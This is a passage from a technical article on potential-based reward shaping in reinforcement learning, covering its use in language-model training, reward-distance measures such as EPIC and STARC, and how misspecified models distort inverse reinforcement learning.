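Xie and colleagues trained with PPO and set both γ and λ to 1, so each token's advantage uses the full return. Shaping then acts as a baseline, equal for every token in a turn to αΦ of the text before that turn. This baseline may reduce noise better than a critic could, because the potential uses the correct answer, which the critic is not given.

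On seven question-answering tests, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly correct answers 41.7 per cent of the time when trained with shaped rewards, against 37.3 per cent for PPO without shaping. Four other models improved by 7 to 34 per cent relative to their own PPO baselines. The unshaped Qwen2.5-7B run got worse partway through training and only partly recovered, so some of the shaped run's gain came from avoiding that decline.

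The choice of teacher shows how much the potential matters. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers:

| Model in training | No shaping | Teacher: copy of itself | Teacher: Qwen3-4B trained with TIPS | Teacher: Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 41.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | about 45.1 | 48.4 | 45.9 | 43.0 |

The formula implies that all of these potentials have the same optimal policies and the same average update. Yet the 7B model did about a fifth worse with either of the other two teachers than with no shaping. Xie and colleagues also found that the gains mostly disappeared when the shaping rewards were very small or very large. Their explanation for the large ones is that they can compete with the final reward. Exact shaping can't do this in the total return, so the damage must come from noise, errors in the critic or some departure from the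 formula in practice. The reported results can't separate these causes.

Refreshing the teacher changes the potential during training. Xie and colleagues also kept one teacher for a whole run, which is closer to the setting of the 1999 theorem. The fixed teacher did worse than one refreshed every 200 updates but still beat PPO without shaping.

These experiments come closest to testing exact shaping in language-model training. No published study seems to have repeated them with a pre-registered design like Khabibullaev and Dandekar's. It would also help to compare exact shaping with the same step rewards without the final deduction. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes using a language model's judgements as the potential for another agent. Its pilot did not use shaping, and the paper leaves the effect on learning speed to future work.

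### Agents that borrow the form

Other methods use differences in potential as a signal for credit without keeping the rest of the construction. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, train agents for household tasks in a text world called ALFWorld and for shopping on a simulated website. They sample a group of attempts at the same task and treat two moments as the same state if the agent sees exactly the same text. The potential of a state is the average return of all visits to it. Each action then gets

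$$\delta=\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

with the final reward in place of Φ(s′) on the last step. An action in a failed attempt can thus earn credit because it led to a state from which other attempts succeeded.

Over an attempt, these differences sum to the final reward minus the potential of the first state, exactly as in shaping. But the method uses each difference separately. It subtracts the average difference among actions taken from the same state, which removes Φ(s) and leaves Φ(s′), and then divides by the standard deviation. The result resembles the one-step errors of an actor-critic method, with a table of averages as the critic. Zheng and colleagues accordingly do not claim that the method has the invariance of shaping.

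They add the result to an advantage based on each attempt's outcome, and reduce the result's weight as the agent gets better at the task. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the extra term raised success in ALFWorld from 89.7 to 93.0 per cent on familiar kinds of task and from 83.7 to 88.7 per cent on unfamiliar ones. When kept at full weight throughout training, the term lowered success on familiar kinds of task to 87.6 per cent. These figures are averages over three evaluation seeds for each trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

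*TACO* (2026), a method for agents that use tools, also takes the difference between two potentials, which come from a probe that estimates a state's value. Because the probe is only approximate and the difference is applied to whole attempts under GRPO's normalisation, the paper offers the theorem as an argument for the design, not as a guarantee for the full method. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) scores partial solutions to maths problems from −1, for confidence in a wrong answer, to +1, for confidence in the right one, and describes this as inspired by shaping.

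In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) reward web agents for reaching milestones on the way to a goal. They write that practical methods like theirs relax the guarantee in exchange for a signal that is easier to learn from. They also say that using milestones only as auxiliary rewards guarantees no bias against the real goal, but this doesn't follow without the exact potential-based form. Their training raised a 12-billion-parameter model's success on a web-navigation benchmark from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent. These figures compare the model before and after this training, so they don't isolate the effect of the milestones.

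### Theorem proving

Proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies mathematics, consist of steps called tactics. The checker can report where a failed proof first goes wrong. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) turn these reports into rewards. Every tactic in an accepted proof receives 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error receive −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones receive −0.1. Kim and Yun subtract the group's average outcome from each reward and add the result to the GRPO advantage at the tactic's first token.

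Kim and Yun show that the rewards along any single proof can be written as differences in a potential, by setting the potential to zero at the end and working backwards, subtracting each reward in turn. The same can be done with any list of numbers. This method gives the theorem statement a potential of −3 when computed from an accepted proof with three tactics, but 0.2 when computed from a proof of the same theorem that fails at the third tactic. A potential function has to assign one number to each state, so these rewards are not potential-based shaping. Kim and Yun present the construction as an interpretation and claim no guarantee.

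The gains over GRPO with outcome rewards alone were small. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, one model's success rate rose from 55.7 to 57.1 per cent with 32 attempts per problem and from 57.9 to 59.2 per cent with 64. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, it rose from 17.4 to 18.6 per cent with 32 attempts and stayed at 19 per cent with 64. Kim and Yun also tried giving each tactic the total of its own and all later rewards, which is closer to how shaping works, but this did slightly worse than giving it only its own reward.

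### Rewards that rank answers alike but train at different speeds

Rewards that rank all answers in the same order can still train a language model at very different speeds. Developers often score answers with a reward model, a network trained to predict human judgements, and measure its accuracy by how often it ranks two answers correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model extremely slowly when it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model tends to write. A less accurate reward model that spreads those scores further apart can then improve the language model more in the same time. Because the spread depends on which answers the language model writes, a reward model that works well for one language model can work badly for another.

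This result concerns reward variance. In the two-route example, shaping changes neither that variance nor the gap between the two answers' rewards. If the rewards were 1 and 1.08 instead of 1 and 1.8, the ranking would be the same, but with both answers equally likely, the exact gradient would fall from 0.2 to 0.02. The result is another reason not to treat two rewards as interchangeable just because they rank all answers the same way.

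GRPO partly avoids the problem, because dividing by the standard deviation undoes any uniform shrinking of the scores, but it doesn't undo uneven changes. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 give the middle answer an advantage of 0. Scores of 0, 0.98 and 1 keep the same order but give the middle answer 0.69, nearly as much as the 0.73 for the best answer, so training reinforces both almost equally.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* uses a bonus for good reasoning to deliberately vary the reward among correct answers. If they all scored 1, the model couldn't learn to prefer one over another. The paper gives a lower bound on how much a small update improves the policy. One term of the bound grows with the variance of the bonus's advantage, and the other grows with how well the bonus agrees with the policy's own advantages. When the method scores whole answers, an exact potential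 would add nothing to either term because its total is the same for every answer to the prompt.

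## When two rewards may be treated as the same

Two rewards can be interchangeable for one purpose and not for another. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by comparing the data someone learns a reward from with what they use the reward for.

Let f be a data source, meaning a function that takes a person's true reward R⋆ and returns the data that the person produces, such as demonstrations. Even with unlimited data, a learning algorithm can only find some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R⋆). All the rewards that produce the same data form a class, and the algorithm may end up with any member of it. Let g be the use, for instance the function that returns an optimal policy. The data are good enough for the use if

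$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2)\quad\text{for all }R_1,R_2,$$

so that every class of f lies inside a class of g. If one step in a calculation discards the potential, no later step can recover it.

In the two-route example, demonstrations from a softmax agent with a known β show only that the far route B leads the near route A by 0.8. B is optimal under every reward with that lead, so the demonstrations are enough to find an optimal policy.

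Now suppose we want to know the policy after k training steps. A learner that follows the exact policy gradient has the same policy under both rewards at every k, because only the lead affects its updates. But a Q-learner that starts from zeros can choose differently under two rewards in the same class. After two sweeps, its greedy choice is A under the original reward and B under the shaped reward with φ = 2. For every k, some potential is large enough to make the greedy choices differ. The demonstrations are therefore enough to determine the policy that Q-learning eventually reaches, but not its policy at any fixed stopping point.

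The value of β matters here too. If the demonstrator's β is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the observer infers a lead of 1.6. The optimal policy is the same, but five exact gradient steps on the inferred reward take the probability of B to 0.842 instead of 0.720.

### What comparisons reveal

People can also compare two pieces of behaviour. In the usual model, a person prefers piece ζ₂ to piece ζ₁ with probability

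$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,[G(\zeta_2)-G(\zeta_1)]}},$$

where G is the discounted reward within the piece. How much such comparisons reveal about the potential depends on whether the pieces are complete trajectories or fragments.

When a person compares complete trajectories with β = 1, they prefer the far route to the near one with probability 0.690 whatever ψ and φ are, because shaping lowers both returns by ψ. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories determine nothing about the potential except its differences between starting states (Theorem 3.9). If some episodes start at m, then without shaping a person prefers collecting the 2 at m to taking the near route with probability 0.731. With φ = 2 and ψ = 0, the returns are 0 and 1, and the probability falls to 0.269. These comparisons therefore determine φ − ψ, but adding the same number to both potentials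 still doesn't change the probabilities.

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine every reward that the agent can receive (Theorem 3.8). The single step B, which ends at m, has reward 0 and the single step A has reward 1, so the person prefers B with probability 0.269. With φ = 2, the rewards become 1.8 and 1, and the probability rises to 0.690. Comparing one step with an empty fragment, whose reward is zero, also determines the level of each reward. In principle, such data are enough to predict any learner after any number of steps in that environment.

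This result holds only if people compare fragments of different lengths. If they compare only single steps, subtracting 1 from every reward changes none of their answers but changes the optimal choice. The rewards become 0 for A, −1 for B and 1 for leaving m, so the far route is worth −0.1 and the near route 0. The result also requires people to judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it. Someone who credits step B with the reward of 2 that follows would prefer B to A with probability 0.690, the same probability that the shaped reward with φ = 2 gives.

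A person who never makes mistakes reveals less about the reward than one who sometimes does, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two returns are, while perfect answers give only their order. Suppose the far route fails half the time and then pays nothing. If success is worth 1.8, the far route averages 0.9 and the near route is better, but if success is worth 3.6, the far route averages 1.8 and is better. A perfect judge ranks success first, the near route second and failure last in both cases, so this ranking doesn't show which route is better.

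When the demonstrations don't determine the potential, it depends on the fitting method. Suppose the method returns the rewards with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the softmax demonstrations. In the two-route example, these rewards are about −0.28 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.26 for leaving m. A Q-learner trained on them takes the far route after one sweep instead of three. Another method might return the version with φ = −2, and the learner would then need five sweeps. Both rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly, so more demonstrations from the same environment wouldn't show which one to give a learner.

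### Distances that remove the potential

Researchers who evaluate a learned reward often want a number for how far it is from the true one. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work well, because shaping can make two equivalent rewards look very different. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that first maps every reward to a standard form:

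$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The states S and S′ and the action A are drawn at random from distributions the user chooses. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the first term by 1, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by 1, and the formula subtracts that average. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfectly opposite rewards. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives the usual reason for removing shaping, which is that it doesn't change which policies are optimal.

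Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of distances that use the environment's transitions as well. These also remove S′-redistribution, which EPIC does not. One of their standard forms is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big],$$

where π is any fixed policy and the average is over the next states that the action can lead to. This is the advantage of action a under π. In the two-route example, a policy that picks either route with equal chance gives s0 a value of 1.4 and m a value of 2. The standard form is therefore −0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for leaving m, for every potential. The last two steps are to divide by the overall size, so that scale doesn't matter, and to measure the distance between the results.

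A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. For example, the bonus of 0.5 on the near route leaves B ahead by 0.3 and gives a standard form of −0.15, 0.15 and 0. Divided by its size, this equals the original reward's standard form divided by its own size, so the distance is zero. Yet the bonus lowers a softmax agent's probability of taking B from 0.690 to 0.574. Rewards at distance zero can therefore differ by more than shaping, and some of these differences change the behaviour of agents that shaping does not affect.

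### What the guarantees promise

EPIC comes with a bound on regret. If someone optimises reward R_B perfectly instead of R_A, their regret under R_A is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where K depends on how well the sampled transitions cover those that the two optimal policies make. With uniform sampling, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, the factor in front of the reward's size and the distance can then reach 1.3 million, so the bound is informative only for tiny distances.

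The bound for STARC distances covers any two policies, optimal or not. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under the two rewards. If J₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2),$$

with a constant U that doesn't depend on the rewards. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: whenever the distance is large, there are two policies for which following the wrong reward costs a lot. EPIC has no such lower bound, because S′-redistribution can give two rewards a positive EPIC distance even though they rank all policies alike.

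This is a strong guarantee for policies that already exist. Suppose a developer has saved ten policies during training. If the distance is zero, the policy with the highest exact average return under the shaped reward also has the highest under the original. Similarly, if a policy's return has risen during training under the shaped reward, it has also risen under the original.

The guarantee doesn't cover which policies training will produce. Although the distance between the rewards is zero, when training stops after two sweeps, only the Q-learner with φ = 2 has found the good route. It has no regret, while the one with φ = −2 has a regret of 0.8. Each learner's regret is the same under either reward, as the theory predicts.

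### Tests against trained policies

Gleave and colleagues checked whether EPIC predicts training results in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point must travel around a wall to a goal. They learned rewards with four methods, trained new policies on each reward and scored those policies by the true reward. They also designed a misleading reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one rarely visited place, where it is higher than at the goal. They averaged returns over nine runs, and the test maze has its wall in a different position.

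| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
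| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

With the mixed sample, smaller distances go with better returns. But the distances depend heavily on the sample. Random moves seldom reach the place where Mirage differs, so on that sample Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that EPIC's standard form also needs the learned reward's output on unrealistic transitions, where that output may be inaccurate.

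In the test maze (last column), policies trained on the comparison-based reward earned more true reward than policies trained on the true reward itself. Perfect training could not produce that result, so unless it is chance, some of the differences come from how easy each reward was to optimise, which EPIC doesn't measure.

The PointMaze experiment compares good rewards with bad ones, rather than shaped versions of the same reward. In a simpler task, where a point moves along a line towards the origin, Gleave and colleagues found an EPIC distance of less than 0.001 between a sparse reward and its shaped version. The shaping term, as printed, is |x′| − |x|, which rewards the agent for moving *away* from the target. The sign may be a mistake, but the EPIC distance would be zero either way, while the choice of sign would surely affect an agent with little training.

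Skalse, Farnik and colleagues ran a much larger test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance built the same way, and a different norm raised the STARC figure to 0.873. But they computed regret only for optimal policies, so the test did not cover partly trained learners.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues also estimated a STARC distance from samples in Reacher, a simulated robot arm, where exact calculation is impossible. The estimated distance between the true reward and a randomly shaped version of it was 0.90, although the correct distance is 0. The estimate was 1.38 for an unrelated random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. They suggest that noise can only increase the estimate because it adds up absolute values. The estimates still ranked the three rewards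 correctly, but 0.90 was too high to show that the shaped reward was equivalent to the true one.

### Should a distance ignore shaping?

There is a good case for leaving the potential out of a distance between rewards. The potential contains no information about which outcomes a person wants, and two people whose rewards differ only by shaping would agree about every pair of policies. Gleave and colleagues object to judging a reward by training on it because a poor result may come from the reward or from the training. A distance that depended on the potential would again mix the effects of the reward with those of training. It would also have to be defined for a particular learner, starting table and stopping time, since a potential that helps one learner can hurt another.

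Shaping also stays harmless when the environment changes, unlike some other differences in reward that demonstrations cannot rule out. Suppose a learned reward includes the earlier S′-redistribution, which gives a reward of 1 for arriving at m and −1 for arriving at its twin. These rewards cancel on average only if B is equally likely to lead to each. If B always leads to the twin in a new environment, B is worth 0.8 there and an optimal agent takes the near route. Skalse and colleagues prove that S′-redistribution can give an action any expected reward in a new environment, wherever that environment's transitions differ from the old ones (Theorem 4.2).

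Even when the distance between two rewards is zero, the choice of which to train on can matter a great deal if the training budget is fixed, as it did for Khabibullaev and Dandekar's SimpleCrossing agents with the small view. It is therefore a mistake to take a distance of zero to mean that either reward can be used for training.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Someone should ignore the potential when asking whether a learned reward expresses the right goal, but must take it into account when asking what a given learner will do with that reward.

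Training on a standard form partly solves this problem. Every reward in a shaping class has the same standard form, so the result no longer depends on which member the fitting method returned. With the random policy's values as the potential, the rewards in the two-route example become −0.4, 0.4 and 0, and even an agent that looks only one step ahead takes the far route. This choice of potential would also work in the benchmark problems that Laidlaw and colleagues found could be solved by acting on the random policy's values. In other problems it could mislead a short-sighted agent, and the Reacher result suggests that the potential may be hard to estimate well enough.

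### Misreading a short-sighted agent

An observer who wrongly assumes that an agent ignores shaping can also infer the wrong reward. A depth-1 softmax agent with β = 1 takes the far route with probability 0.269. An observer who believes that the agent is Boltzmann-rational computes ln(0.269/0.731) = −1 and concludes that the agent values A above B by 1, but B is actually better by 0.8. If the observer already knows the other rewards, they must conclude that the agent places no value on the 2 at the end of the far route. An assistant acting on that conclusion would steer the agent to the near route and leave it 0.8 worse off.

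The mistake depends on the potential. If the agent's own reward is the shaped version with φ = 2, the observer infers that B leads by 0.8, which happens to be correct. With φ = −2, the observer infers that A leads by 2.8. The three agents' rewards are equivalent in the sense of the 1999 theorem, but the observer attributes a different preference to each agent. No rule that assumes shaping invariance can be right about all the agents that lack it, because when two equivalent rewards produce different behaviour, it gives the wrong preference for at least one of them.

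*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of misreading in simulation. When the observer knew how the simulated person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes made the reward easier to infer. Inference got much worse when the observer always assumed a Boltzmann-rational person, and this loss was much larger than the differences between kinds of irrationality. For example, a person in a grid who can see only four steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is out of sight. An observer who assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational takes this as evidence that the larger reward is not much larger.

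An observer who knows the agent's depth avoids the false conclusion but still can't infer the payoff at m from a depth-1 agent's choices at s0. If the agent could also leave m without collecting, its choices there would show that collecting is better by 2, but not whether either option is worth having. Skalse and Abate treat planning to a fixed depth as a discount function, so their results on what behaviour doesn't reveal about the reward apply to it too.

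Skalse and Abate study wrong models more generally in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. Leaving aside some technical conditions, they call a model f robust to an agent g, up to an error ε, if every reward that the observer could infer by applying f to g's behaviour is within STARC distance ε of the true reward. A softmax model f is robust to g only if g behaves exactly as f would under a slightly different reward. A model with the wrong β is robust with ε = 0, because the error changes only the scale of the inferred reward.

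Any model that is invariant to shaping with its own discount rate γ fails for every other γ, however close, at any ε below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9. The far route gives a reward of 178 at once and −198 on the next step. The agent values it at 178 − 0.89 × 198 = 1.78 and mostly takes it, so the observer infers that the far route is better than the near one. At a rate of 0.9, however, the true rewards make the far route worth 178 − 0.9 × 198 = −0.2, which is 1.2 less than the near route.

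The example also shows how much the theorem depends on extreme rewards. Most people's preferences don't look like a payment of 178 followed almost immediately by a loss of 198, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results. The restricted set would still have to include the true reward, which is hard to ensure. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), found the Boltzmann-rational model substantially more robust than a model that assumes optimal behaviour, but neither model is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transitions.

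Small errors in the observed policy can be just as damaging. A softmax agent with β = 1 takes B 50.25 per cent of the time if B leads by 0.01, and 49.75 per cent of the time if A leads by 0.01. A thousand observations can't reliably separate these two cases, although their rewards rank the routes in opposite orders and are at the maximum STARC distance from each other. In this example, mistaking either reward for the other loses only 0.01 in reward. The STARC distance doesn't reflect how small that loss is, because it divides by the size of the reward.

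Learning the agent's limits along with its reward is difficult. As Skalse and Abate report, Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both from a single data set. The probability of 0.269 is equally consistent with a far-sighted agent that doesn't care about the delayed reward and a depth-1 agent that does. Changing the delay would distinguish them. If B gave its reward of 2 immediately, the depth-1 agent would take it with probability 0.731, but the probability under the observer's original theory would still be 0.269.

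### Checks before swapping one reward for another

A developer who replaces a reward with a shaped version can catch several mistakes by adding up the shaping terms in some recorded episodes, using the learner's actual discount rate, and comparing each total with −Φ(s0). If the totals don't match, the shaping is not neutral. With a learner that discounts at 0.4, φ = 2 and ψ = 0, the shaping terms add up to 1 on the far route and 0 on the near one, which reveals a mismatched discount. The same check catches a nonzero terminal potential. If that potential is 10, the other potentials are zero and γ = 0.9, the totals are 8.1 and 9.

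The fix for a nonzero potential at a terminal state is to set it to zero. If the episode stops at a time limit instead, the potential has to match how the learner values the future at that point.

Subtracting Φ from the learner's starting values (its initial Q-table or critic), or from a planner's leaf evaluation, cancels the shaping, provided that any automatic rescaling uses the same scale under both rewards. The subtraction makes sense only if switching rewards is supposed to change nothing. Someone who adds shaping to speed up learning wants to leave the starting values unchanged.

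The potential is often unknown because the reward was fitted. The developer can then shape the learned reward with a few different potentials, train on each version for the planned number of steps and compare the policies. If they differ a lot, the result depends on which potential the fitting happened to produce, and the developer needs a longer training run, a learner less sensitive to the potential or a deliberately chosen potential.

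The final comparison of trained policies should use the original reward, complete episodes and the same starting states. Raw training scores under different shaped rewards are not comparable, because each potential shifts them by a different amount. With ψ = −2, a policy that always takes the near route scores 3 under the shaped reward, while one that always takes the far route scores 1.8 under the original. Each reward also needs several training runs, because in experiments like Khabibullaev and Dandekar's, some runs under the same reward learned the task and others never did.
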